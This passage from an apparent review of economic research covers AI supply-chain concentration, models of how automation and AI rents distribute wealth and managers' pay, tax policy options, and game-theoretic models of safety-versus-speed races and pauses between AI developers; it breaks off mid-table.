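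Two assumptions in this model favor a balanced market. A follower can catch up with a single success, however far behind it is, and a lead never makes the leader's research easier. The second assumption fails if better AI speeds up AI research. Followers then have to catch up by imitation with a leader that is getting faster, as in Sytsma's equations. Korinek and Vipra propose requiring developers to share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the best tools, which would raise h. They add that safety may sometimes have to take priority over competition, since an open release could give anyone access to dangerous capabilities.

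### Concentration further up the supply chain

All these models treat developers as the firms that matter, but developers depend on suppliers with far fewer rivals. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. On the scale that competition authorities use, the index runs to 10,000 for a monopoly, and American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be equally concentrated. These are the figures as of July 2026:

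| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 1,149 | 8.7 | Largest has 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Top three have 63% |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | Top three have 74% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Largest has about 57% |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC has 90% |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML has 100% |
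| Gallium production, by country | 9,804 | 1.0 | China has 99% |

The top figure is the least certain. It comes from one day's usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and its users probably switch models more readily than most. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI's models powered 69 percent of spending on generative AI, counting Microsoft's products that used them. That share alone would put the index at almost 4,800. The two figures must differ partly because of new competitors, but also because of the choice of measure.

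Measured concentration also depends on whether developers are counted individually or grouped by country. Based on the number of leading models released, Akimitsu puts the index at around 490 in 2025 when each developer counts separately. When all developers in a country count as one, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first months of 2026, though the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. A market that looks competitive at the level of firms can therefore look like a contest between the United States and China at the level of countries.

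The main danger with a hardware mineral is losing the supply, because its price hardly matters. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add less than 1 percent to that cost, but a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it. China restricted exports of gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Western refineries could recover far more of it, so the bottleneck is not geological. New capacity could reduce the concentration of supply, but slowly.

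Rules aimed only at model developers would affect the layer that is already the least concentrated. A data-sharing rule might keep nine developers in business, but all nine could still depend on the same chip-packaging company and the same maker of chip-printing machines. If one of those suppliers favoured one developer, the model market could tip even if customers could switch easily and rivals could imitate models cheaply. The rules might still be worth having, since a concentration index from a single day does not show whether the model market will stay open.

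Akimitsu concludes that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers, and that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy. This is a little too strong, because European competition law applies to ASML, a Dutch company. That law can stop a monopolist from abusing its position, but it cannot create a second manufacturer.

The index also treats every developer as independent, although many share investors and suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) begins to record these links, using more than 13,000 public documents that mention about 9,700 organisations. The map can reveal circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. It leaves out private deals, and because the search began with 36 model providers, its coverage is best around the large ones.

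## Who receives the income when machines do the work

Competition among AI developers does not determine which households receive the income. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) uses an agent-based model of one country to trace that income. He finds that its distribution depends on what the government taxes and whether the AI's owners live at home or abroad. In this section, an outcome is balanced if wealth is spread widely across households, and winner-take-all if one owner or a very small group holds nearly all of it. Gini coefficients in this section measure inequality in wealth unless they are labeled as covering pay.

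### Accounts that have to balance

Wossnig's model has 2,000 households, one firm that stands for all business, a government and the rest of the world. It runs for 600 periods, each in effect a year, since the interest, depreciation and return figures are annual. Households work, save and buy shares. The firm pays wages, dividends and taxes. The government spends a tenth of output on running costs and may also pay a basic income, an equal, unconditional payment to everyone. Foreigners can own shares in the firm and license AI to it.

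The model is stock-flow consistent, which means that every payment by one party is a receipt for another and every debt is somebody's asset. In each period, the four parties' deposits and debts must add up to zero, and their net worths must add up to the value of the country's capital. Money that leaves as a licence fee must therefore appear in another party's accounts, and this rule produces the model's most striking result.

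Wossnig models production in two ways. In the simpler version, people do some tasks and capital does the rest, and automation raises capital's share of tasks from 50 to about 95 percent on a preset schedule. The fuller version separates routine work, done by people and robots, from cognitive work, done by people and AI. Robots gradually take over routine tasks from period 60. AI starts taking over cognitive tasks in period 110, moves faster and ends up doing about 99 percent of them. Unlike in Sytsma's model, machines are poor substitutes for the people who remain (the elasticity of substitution is 0.6), so the last human tasks keep some value.

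### Why wealth concentrates

Households earn different returns on their shares, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. From one year to the next, a household keeps 92 percent of its advantage, so the advantage halves in about eight years. A household whose return starts 5 points above average and that has no further luck ends up nearly twice as rich as an average one. Wealth doesn't keep concentrating forever, because workers keep buying shares out of their wages and newcomers with little wealth replace 2 percent of households each year.

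With no government, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 and the richest 1 percent own 24 percent of the wealth, which is unequal but far from winner-take-all. The result depends heavily on the spread of returns, which Wossnig took from published estimates. A spread of 3 points gives a Gini of 0.44, and a spread of 7 points gives 0.75. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a wealth Gini of 0.75 for the United States.

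### Taxing wealth and taxing income

In the simpler version, a wealth tax of 1 percent a year lowers the Gini to 0.19, and a tax of 2 percent lowers it to 0.15. Higher rates do not lower it further, and at 5 percent the Gini is 0.17. An income tax of 30 percent that pays for a basic income leaves the Gini at 0.58, close to its level without any government.

One likely reason is that capital earns little when it is plentiful. If shares yield 1 percent a year, a 30 percent tax on that income takes 0.3 percent of their value each year, while a 2 percent wealth tax takes 2 percent. The difference becomes enormous over several centuries.

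Households in Wossnig's model can avoid the wealth tax and move shares abroad, but both responses are mild. A 2 percent tax shrinks the taxable base by only 1.5 percent under his formula. Even at a 5 percent rate, households hold less than 8 percent of their wealth offshore, and counting that wealth barely changes the Gini. The government also accepts shares as payment at book value, so nobody has to sell in a falling market. Wossnig accepts that a real wealth tax would probably achieve less than it does in the model.

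The Gini of 0.15 also leaves out the government, which is the largest shareholder. Under the wealth taxes, the government's net worth reaches five to seven times yearly output, while the economy's whole capital stock is worth roughly eight to ten times yearly output. Wossnig calls this "an emergent socialisation of capital". If a government owned 99 percent of everything and households shared the last 1 percent equally, the household Gini would be zero. So whether this outcome is balanced depends on who controls the government's shares and who gets the dividends.

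### Why solvency is a separate question

How widely a policy spreads wealth doesn't determine whether the government can fund its spending. The 30 percent income tax hardly changes the Gini, but it covers the basic income and the running costs. State ownership and a citizens' fund that pays out the state's dividends both spread wealth widely, but they combine the same kinds of spending with an income tax of only 15 percent. They run permanent deficits and end with debts of about 420 times yearly output.

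That debt is so large mostly because the simulation covers a long period. At the model's 2 percent interest rate, a debt of 0.3 percent of yearly output would grow to 420 times output after 600 years if the economy did not grow. The important result is that the debt keeps growing, because taxes never catch up with spending.

More moderate automation could also strain government finances. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to the European Union, where taxes take about 37 percent of labour income but only 20 percent of capital income. In its main case, automation shifts about 4.5 percent of output from labour to capital, which reduces government revenue by 0.8 percent of output. If public services grow with demand as people get richer, the deficit rises by almost 0.9 percent of output, even though the economy is 12 percent larger. If governments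 keep services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of output.

### A return on robots and a rent on AI

The fuller version of Wossnig's model has two kinds of machine income. Robots earn an ordinary return because anyone can buy more of them, so competition pushes the return down until it barely covers their cost. AI software earns a rent, meaning income above what competition would allow, because few firms have a good AI model and they can charge well above the cost of running it.

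Wossnig sets this rent at a quarter of the value produced in cognitive work. Cognitive work makes up about half of output, so the rent comes to about 13 percent of output. He based that share on estimates of markups at large firms, since the leading AI developers were still making losses. The estimate assumes that today's competition between developers will fade.

He regards an eighth as a cautious figure and also tries larger rents, with a foreign owner who pays no tax on them:

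| Assumption | Rent as a share of output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed markup on AI | About an eighth | About 70% |
| Markup rises as AI becomes essential | About a quarter | 82% |
| AI takes over a growing part of the economy | About a fifth | 95–99% |
| Both of these | Nearly half | 95–99% |
| Robots' software earns a rent too | About a quarter | Almost all |

Oddly, a rent of a fifth of output can lead to more foreign ownership than a rent of a quarter. Foreign ownership evidently depends on more than the size of the rent, but Wossnig does not explore why.

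### How the capital ends up abroad

Foreign ownership gradually rises in the basic model because the model has no trade in goods. A foreign owner cannot spend its licence fees on the country's cars or holidays, so it can only buy the country's assets. If capital is worth nine years of output, licence fees of 13 percent of output are enough to buy 1.4 percent of the capital every year.

Without the rent, foreign ownership shrinks instead. In a run of the simpler version, it falls from 60 percent of the capital to less than 5 percent by about period 170, because domestic savers and the government buy most of the new shares. As in Sytsma's simulations, the size of the initial lead matters less than whether something keeps adding to it.

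If trade is allowed and the owner spends its entire rent on the country's goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but less investment stays at home and output is about 70 to 75 percent of what it would otherwise be. Wossnig thinks owners would spend about half their rent this way. For a fixed markup, then, 70 percent foreign ownership is the extreme case, not a central estimate.

### Countries that own the AI and countries that import it

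The model can represent a country like the United States or one like Britain, depending on a single setting, the share of AI software that foreigners own. If the owners live at home, the rent stays in the country and capital does not move abroad, but the wealth Gini is 0.60, compared with 0.54 in the importing country. The importing country looks more equal because the richest beneficiaries of its AI use live elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues derive the same effect from a formula and point out that foreign ownership makes the country as a whole poorer.

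The gap between 0.54 and 0.60 is probably too small, because Wossnig assumes the rent goes to all domestic shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which leaves the share of the top 1 percent unchanged. Real AI companies have far fewer owners than the stock market as a whole.

A country that owns the AI can tax its resident owners. But in this version of the model, a 5 percent wealth tax only brings the Gini back to about the importing country's level, whereas the same rate lowered it to 0.17 in the simpler version. Wossnig does not explain the difference. The headline figure of 0.15 therefore applies to an economy without an AI rent and is not a reasonable expectation for one where the rent is large.

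An importing country cannot use a wealth tax, because the software belongs to people outside its reach. Corporation tax does not work either, since the local firm deducts the licence fee as a cost. Wossnig compares the remaining options:

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, % of output | Capital in foreign hands | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% | 0.540 |
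| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% tax on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.506 |
| Robot tax and AI levy together, with computing at home | 5.2 | 48% | 0.531 |

The robot tax is easy to collect but does not fall on the rent. The AI levy and the tax on licence fees raise similar amounts, but only the tax on licence fees falls entirely on the rent. The rent is worth 13 percent of output and the levy takes a tenth of it, or 1.3 percent of output, so roughly two thirds of the levy's revenue must come from AI's ordinary income. This difference probably explains why the tax on licence fees does more to slow the foreign owner's purchases.

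The owner can avoid some tax by booking part of the fee in a low-tax country, but moving the servers abroad does not help avoid either tax. When Wossnig allows this booking in the model, revenue under the strongest combination of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 percent. The taxes can also provoke political retaliation, which the model leaves out. The United States has threatened tariffs over digital taxes on its companies, and Canada has repealed its tax. Competition from free AI models would reduce foreign ownership without provoking retaliation, but it would leave no rent to tax.

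### How much the tests show

Wossnig repeated most experiments with 10 to 12 sets of random numbers, and the tax comparison above with five. In a check with 16 sets, foreign ownership varied by at most about 0.2 percentage points, so chance has little effect on the averages.

A Sobol analysis varies several parameters together and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the result. Wossnig varied eight parameters over about 1,150 runs of the wealth-tax case. For the Gini coefficient, the spread of returns scores 0.61 and the persistence of returns 0.24, where 1 would mean that all the variation involves that parameter. Tax avoidance and moving wealth abroad score 0.05 to 0.06 each, though a repeat of the analysis put them nearer 0.13. The government's net worth depends almost entirely on how easily capital replaces labour.

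He also tested for stability. The capital stock is stable under every policy, and a disturbance to it shrinks by half in 6 to 34 years. Government debt is not stable, because interest adds 2 percent to it every year unless a surplus pays it down. "Stable" here describes the total amount of capital, not who owns it.

None of these tests changes the model's closure, the fixed rules that make supply and demand match. In the model, the economy always produces as much as it can, saving always equals investment, and shares always trade at book value. Mass layoffs therefore cannot cause a recession in the model, and it has no credit crises or bubbles. Households do not change their plans when they see a tax coming. Wossnig says his magnitudes are illustrative and unemployment is the least certain, because it varies by more than 20 percentage points depending on a parameter that nobody has measured.

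He is more confident in the ranking of the taxes, but much of that ranking follows from his definitions. The model treats the rent as a deductible licence fee and assumes that robots earn no rent, so corporation tax and robot taxes necessarily miss it. He also concludes that taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would miss the rent, but the model contains no tokens. The simulation itself adds the link between an untaxed rent and the ownership of capital, and a rough idea of how strong that link could be.

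### Managers' pay and the limits of attention

Pay can concentrate as well as wealth for as long as people still have jobs. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models managers whose AI handles the routine part of supervision. At the start, each worker takes up 0.3 of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise 3.3 workers. AI reduces that time, and may reduce it more for skilled managers. But some decisions still need a person, such as an editor's choice whether to run a contested story. Farach calls the time these take, per worker, the floor. With a floor f, the formula is

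time per worker = f + (0.3 − f)/(1 + K·s^β)

Here K is the amount of AI, s is the manager's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how much more the skilled gain from AI. The largest possible team is one divided by the time per worker, so it can never exceed 1/f. A manager's pay rises with team size to the power 0.65.

The table applies this formula to two managers with skills of 1 and 0.5 when β is 3.

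| Amount of AI (K) | Team sizes, no floor | Pay ratio | Team sizes, floor of 0.06 | Pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 37 and 7.5 | 2.8 | 12.2 and 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 337 and 45 | 3.7 | 16.0 and 12.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3,337 and 420 | 3.8 | 16.6 and 16.2 | 1.0 |

With a floor, the better manager pulls ahead at first but runs out of attention at about 17 workers. The other manager reaches the same limit later, and the difference in pay disappears. Without a floor, both teams grow forever and the difference remains, but the pay ratio levels off at just under 4.

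If some managers need less time per decision than others, they keep larger teams permanently. Farach simulates 20 managers whose minimum time per decision falls as their skill rises. The Gini coefficient of their pay eventually settles at 0.228 whatever the value of β, because β affects only how fast each manager approaches that minimum. When β is 3, the Gini overshoots, reaching 0.279 when K is 10 before falling back. When β is 0.2, it is only 0.105 at the same K and still rising. Measuring inequality halfway through the transition would therefore give the wrong impression of which case has further to rise.

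Another simulation adds 400 workers and sorts the best of them to the best managers. It has four regimes, which combine a low or high β with a fixed or growing number of tasks. These are the results when K is 10 and there is no floor:

| Regime | Gini for managers' pay | Average manager's pay relative to average worker's | Workers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle Compression (low β, fixed tasks) | 0.143 | 5.4 | 200 |
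| Rising Tide (low β, growing tasks) | 0.267 | 10.8 | 400 |
| Winner Takes All (high β, fixed tasks) | 0.378 | 5.4 | 200 |
| Creative Destruction (high β, growing tasks) | 0.401 | 6.7 | 250 |

The regimes' names are misleading. Managers' pay is more unequal in Creative Destruction than in Winner Takes All, and no single manager takes nearly everything in any regime. The gap between managers and workers is widest in Rising Tide, which is named for the fact that everyone finds work. Because most people had no job and no pay at the start, the Gini for the whole simulated economy falls from about 0.82 to 0.43.

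With a floor of 0.06, the Gini for managers' pay in Rising Tide falls to 0.126, but only 234 workers have jobs because the 20 managers cannot supervise more than that. Firms could avoid this by promoting some of the unemployed to manager, but the model keeps the number of managers fixed.

The September 2026 version corrects two claims in the earlier one. Farach had written that managers' pay becomes unequal faster when β is higher. This is false for two managers with skills of 0.25 and 0.5 and no floor, because the initial rise in inequality is proportional to 0.5^β − 0.25^β, which is 0.25 when β is 1 but only 0.11 when β is 3. Farach also wrote that a floor would leave the four regimes essentially unchanged, but in the new version floors determine where inequality ends up. Nobody has measured the floors. If AI also learned to make the remaining decisions, the floor would fall to zero and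 nothing would limit the size of a team.

### Basic income, shared ownership and taxes on compute

Growiec and colleagues compare policies across three stages: AI as a tool, automation of some essential tasks, and automation of all of them. In their model, output needs both physical capital, which includes robots and computing hardware, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other. While some essential tasks require people, workers still receive a substantial share of income as wages. Once AI can do all the thinking, hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share of income approaches 100 percent.

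For example, if hardware and thinking have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, each earns half of the income when there is as much thinking as hardware. When there is nine times as much thinking, hardware earns 90 percent. Hardware's share approaches 100 percent only if thinking keeps outgrowing hardware. Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case hardware's share would level off below 100 percent.

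Wossnig reaches the opposite result. He expects software to earn a lasting rent and hardware to earn almost nothing, while they expect software to earn almost nothing because it is easy to copy onto any available machine. The results differ because the models treat different things as scarce. His requires a developer that can keep others from using equally good software, and theirs requires hardware that nobody can build fast enough. Current evidence is closer to their result, since the market for AI models has many more competitors than the markets for advanced chip packaging or chip-making machines, but that could change if one developer pulled ahead.

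The disagreement matters for policy because a tax works only where there is income. These are the effects that Growiec and colleagues expect once AI can do all essential work:

| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income after taxes and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in capital for everyone | More equal | More equal |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | More equal |
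| Permits to build compute and robots, with the proceeds paid out | Unchanged | More equal |
| Consumption tax, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat more equal |
| Tax on AI use, such as a token tax, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | No lasting change |

They argue that a basic income alone does not reduce inequality, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the differences unchanged. The differences do stay the same in money terms, but they shrink relative to average income. If two people earn 10 and 90 and each receives another 50, the difference is still 80, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.2. They are right that the source of the money matters more, since a basic income paid for by taxing wages would run out of funds as wages disappeared.

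Shared ownership, also called universal basic capital, gives each person shares that they cannot sell. At first it can produce the same incomes as a tax. Suppose one of ten people owns all the capital, which earns 100 a year. A 50 percent tax on those earnings, shared equally among all ten, gives nine people 5 each and the owner 55. Dividing half of the shares equally among the ten produces the same incomes, and either policy lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.9 to 0.45.

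The difference appears when the economy grows. If capital income doubles and the basic income stays at 5, the owner receives 155 and the Gini rises to 0.675. With shared ownership, everyone's dividends double and the Gini stays at 0.45. Linking the basic income to capital income would also keep the Gini at 0.45, but the owner would have a reason to lobby against the link every year, and to hide capital or move it abroad. Permits are harder to evade than a tax because the owner has to buy them before building anything. Shared ownership needs protection too, because if people could sell their shares, the poorest would probably sell first and ownership would concentrate again.

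Growiec and colleagues find token taxes the least effective policy, because the income share of AI software eventually vanishes. They think such a tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, since so few people own AI companies. *Position* (2026) argues for token taxes only during this early period, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A token tax that worked for ten years could still be worth having.

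Taxing AI to share the gains from growth can also slow that growth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend that taxes distinguish between AI services that people consume and AI that firms use to produce more. A consumption tax does this, but it would miss most of the economy if AI systems used most of what they produced to build more AI systems.

For that case, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat setting the tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Suppose a stock of AI capital worth 100 grows by 20 percent a year. If people take 20 every year, they can do so forever, but the stock stays at 100. If they take only 10 percent of the stock each year, they receive 10 at first, but the stock grows by about 10 percent a year, and after seven or eight years they receive more than 20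 a year. The right tax rate therefore depends on how much people value income now over income later, and on whether they can still collect the tax when the stock is much larger.

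## How the prize and the rules shape a race between developers

Tax and ownership rules divide the gains after AGI arrives, but developers and governments start racing before then, and what they expect the winner to get affects how much danger they will accept to come first. Sytsma's simulations leave out this danger, but in the models below, a rushed AI can cause a disaster that ruins both winner and loser. In most of these models, the racers know in advance the prize share, which is the fraction of the total gain that goes to the winner. In this section, an outcome is balanced if the prize share is close to one half, and winner-take-all if it is close to one.

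### Safety that costs speed

Most of this work starts from the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes its rules. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the best performance wins. If the winner's safety is 0.3, its AI has a 30 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

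Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, both know this, and the loser gets nothing. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its performance would be 0.2, and the follower could beat it with a safety of just under 0.2. The follower would, because a one-in-five chance of the prize is better than no chance. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which gives it a performance of 0.4, as high as the follower can reach with no safety. The chance of a disaster is then 70 percent.

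If the loser instead gets half as much as the winner, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. The follower could still overtake it with a safety of just under 0.3, but a 30 percent chance of the full prize is worth no more than a 60 percent chance of half. The chance of a disaster falls to 40 percent, although neither team has become more capable. The benefit is much smaller in a close race. If the follower's capability is 0.6, the chance of a disaster is 90 percent when the loser gets nothing and still 80 percent when it gets half.

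### A game with two equilibria

A simpler game shows why sharing the prize may not be enough. Two actors each choose to be careful or fast. The prize is worth 1, of which the winner gets w and the loser 1 − w. Actors who choose the same speed are equally likely to win, and a fast actor always beats a careful one. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a fast winner causes one with probability d, and a disaster leaves both actors with nothing.

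If both are careful, each expects 1/2. An actor that switches to fast expects (1 − d)w, so mutual care is a Nash equilibrium if

w ≤ 1/(2(1 − d))

When d is 0.2, the limit is 0.625. If both actors are fast, each expects (1 − d)/2, and an actor that slows down alone expects (1 − d)(1 − w). Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium if w is at least one half, which it always is. The risk of disaster does not affect this second condition, because the risk stays the same when only one actor slows down.

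The table shows the results when d is 0.2. In every row, each actor expects 0.50 if both are careful and 0.40 if both are fast.

| Prize share (w) | A lone fast actor expects | Its careful rival expects | Equilibria | Confidence in the rival's care that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Care; racing only just | None |
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Care and racing | 40% |
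| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.32 | Care and racing | 80% |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Racing; care only just | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | Racing | No level is enough |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Racing | No level is enough |

When the winner's share of the prize (w) is between 0.5 and 0.625, care is possible but not ensured. The last column gives the probability of a careful rival at which an actor is indifferent between the two choices, which is (1 − d)(2w − 1)/d. Each percentage point taken off the winner's share in this range lowers that probability by eight points. Above 0.625, reducing the share has no effect until it reaches that level.

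The winner also has to honour the agreement. If the actors agree that the winner's share will be 0.55 but think it might keep everything, they will be careful only if they believe there is at least a five-in-six chance that it will comply. At a nine-in-ten chance, the winner's expected share is 0.595, and each actor needs to be 76 percent confident that the other will be careful, up from 40 percent if compliance were certain. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to hold to any promise, so agreements to share the prize are least credible in the most dangerous races.

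A worse disaster helps sustain mutual care but does not rule out mutual racing. If a disaster gives each actor a payoff of −1 instead of 0, mutual care is an equilibrium up to a prize share of 0.875, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every share.

### How far competition pushes a dangerous technology

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why that shared preference might not produce a pause.

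In one model of the race, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed. Each continues until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, both face some probability per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. Once both have stopped, this risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

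Continuing for a moment raises a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also puts all of them at risk. A firm gains from continuing if the percentage is larger than the hazard. From this comparison, Fudenberg and Koh derive two limits on how far the more advanced firm goes in any equilibrium, provided each firm sees at once when the other stops:

- The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never got started. Competition only adds to the gain from advancing, so no equilibrium ends earlier.
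- The upper bound is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival had just stopped. A firm that stops here knows that its rival will see this and will then want to stop too, so no equilibrium goes further.

In one example, firms divide profits according to who is ahead. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, and adding it up over time gives the chances of disaster in the table. The table's first column shows how sharply profits depend on a firm's position in the race.

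| Share of profits for a firm one time unit ahead | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of disaster by the lower bound | Chance of disaster by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

When a firm's position in the race doesn't affect its profits, the firms stop early. When a small lead brings 73 percent of the profits, they may accept a 78 percent chance of disaster before stopping. They accept this risk because the model counts only their own lost profits and they care about average profit, not its variability. A firm that also counted harm to others would stop sooner.

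Within the bounds, either the firms stop together at the upper bound, or one stops first and the other continues for a while. They can't stop together any earlier, because each would rather go a little further after the other stops.

The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which existing technology stays dangerous. How fast the risk is growing then determines how much it restrains a firm, so a high but steady risk has no such effect. Raising the background risk even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

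### Slow news and distrust

Suppose now that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the hazard. If the average delay is too long, stopping first is not worth it, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

In the main numerical example, with a hazard of 1, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth only 1.2. Stopping first is still worthwhile with an average delay of up to 15 time units, even though a disaster would arrive after one unit on average. The gain from stopping together is so large that a small chance of the rival following in time is enough. With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so they hold out against each other for a while. The time they waste shrinks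 roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is not of this type. There are two ways for willing firms to stop. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. Converting their formulas into probabilities gives these thresholds for the same example:

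| Average delay before a firm detects a stop | Trust below which every equilibrium races forever | Trust above which stopping first pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

When trust is below the first threshold, nobody ever stops. Between the two thresholds, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, as in the game of care and speed. Above the second threshold, racing forever becomes unlikely. If the delay is 2 and trust is 50 percent, two willing firms race forever in at most 4.4 percent of cases.

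As detection gets faster, the first threshold rises before it falls, so faster detection can make stopping harder. A firm that has agreed to stop at a set time can cheat by racing on until it sees that the other has stopped. If detection is fast, it loses little by doing this, because it soon learns that the other has stopped and can then stop too. But if both firms reason this way, neither stops. Faster detection therefore undermines a joint stop, but it also makes stopping first more attractive because the rival follows sooner.

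When trust is about 8 percent, the firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than 2.3 time units. If better monitoring cuts the delay to between 0.56 and 2.3, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, a firm benefits from stopping first, and the race can end.

The range of trust in which the reversal happens depends on how patient the firms are. In this example, it is about 7 to 12 percent, which is very low. If the firms discounted future profits five times as heavily, it would be 22 to 36 percent, a plausible level of trust between bitter rivals. A monitoring agreement that speeds up detection only slightly could then do harm.

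### Slowing down instead of stopping

Real developers can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed up to a maximum at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Both firms are at risk only while the best AI is beyond what safety research can handle. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing together at the speed of safety research.

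The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the safe level.

| Speed of safety research, relative to maximum development speed | Only racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is below | Only pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is above |
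|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium when safety research moves at half speed, both are equilibria at 80 percent, and pacing is the only one at 90 percent. Funding safety research therefore makes it easier for developers to agree to pace at the same level of danger, because pacing no longer means giving up much growth.

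If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms profit more from racing together than from pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to pace. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race regardless gains by slowing down for a while, because only the leading AI creates the risk. A very high hazard can therefore rule out racing here, unlike in the game of care and speed.

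How much effect safety research has depends on how the hazard behaves near the safe level. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from that level, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

Secret progress weakens such an arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever once they see a violation, but by then the violator has built up a lasting lead. With safety research at half speed and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6, and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing can thus survive a lag about seven times as long when the technology is more dangerous. Outside evaluators who track a company's internal research, such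 as the non-profit METR, could shorten the lag without anyone releasing a model.

Faster news can only help in this version, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can also do harm. The firms here are already pacing and know their rivals are rational, so all that matters is how soon they catch a violation. In the earlier game, they are still racing and have to decide who goes first. Monitoring is therefore more reliable for keeping an existing agreement than for starting one between rivals who barely trust each other.

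### Moratoria and the winner's advantage

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium between two states on artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses to be completely safe. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. If control is kept, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be larger than the prize.

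Unlike in the game of care and speed, a cautious state can still beat a hasty one. How often it does so depends on how noisy the race is. These are the cutoffs for two equally capable states, with the winner's advantage converted into a prize share:

| Prize share | Noise in who wins | Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if C is above | Mutual racing is an equilibrium if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
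| 100% | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
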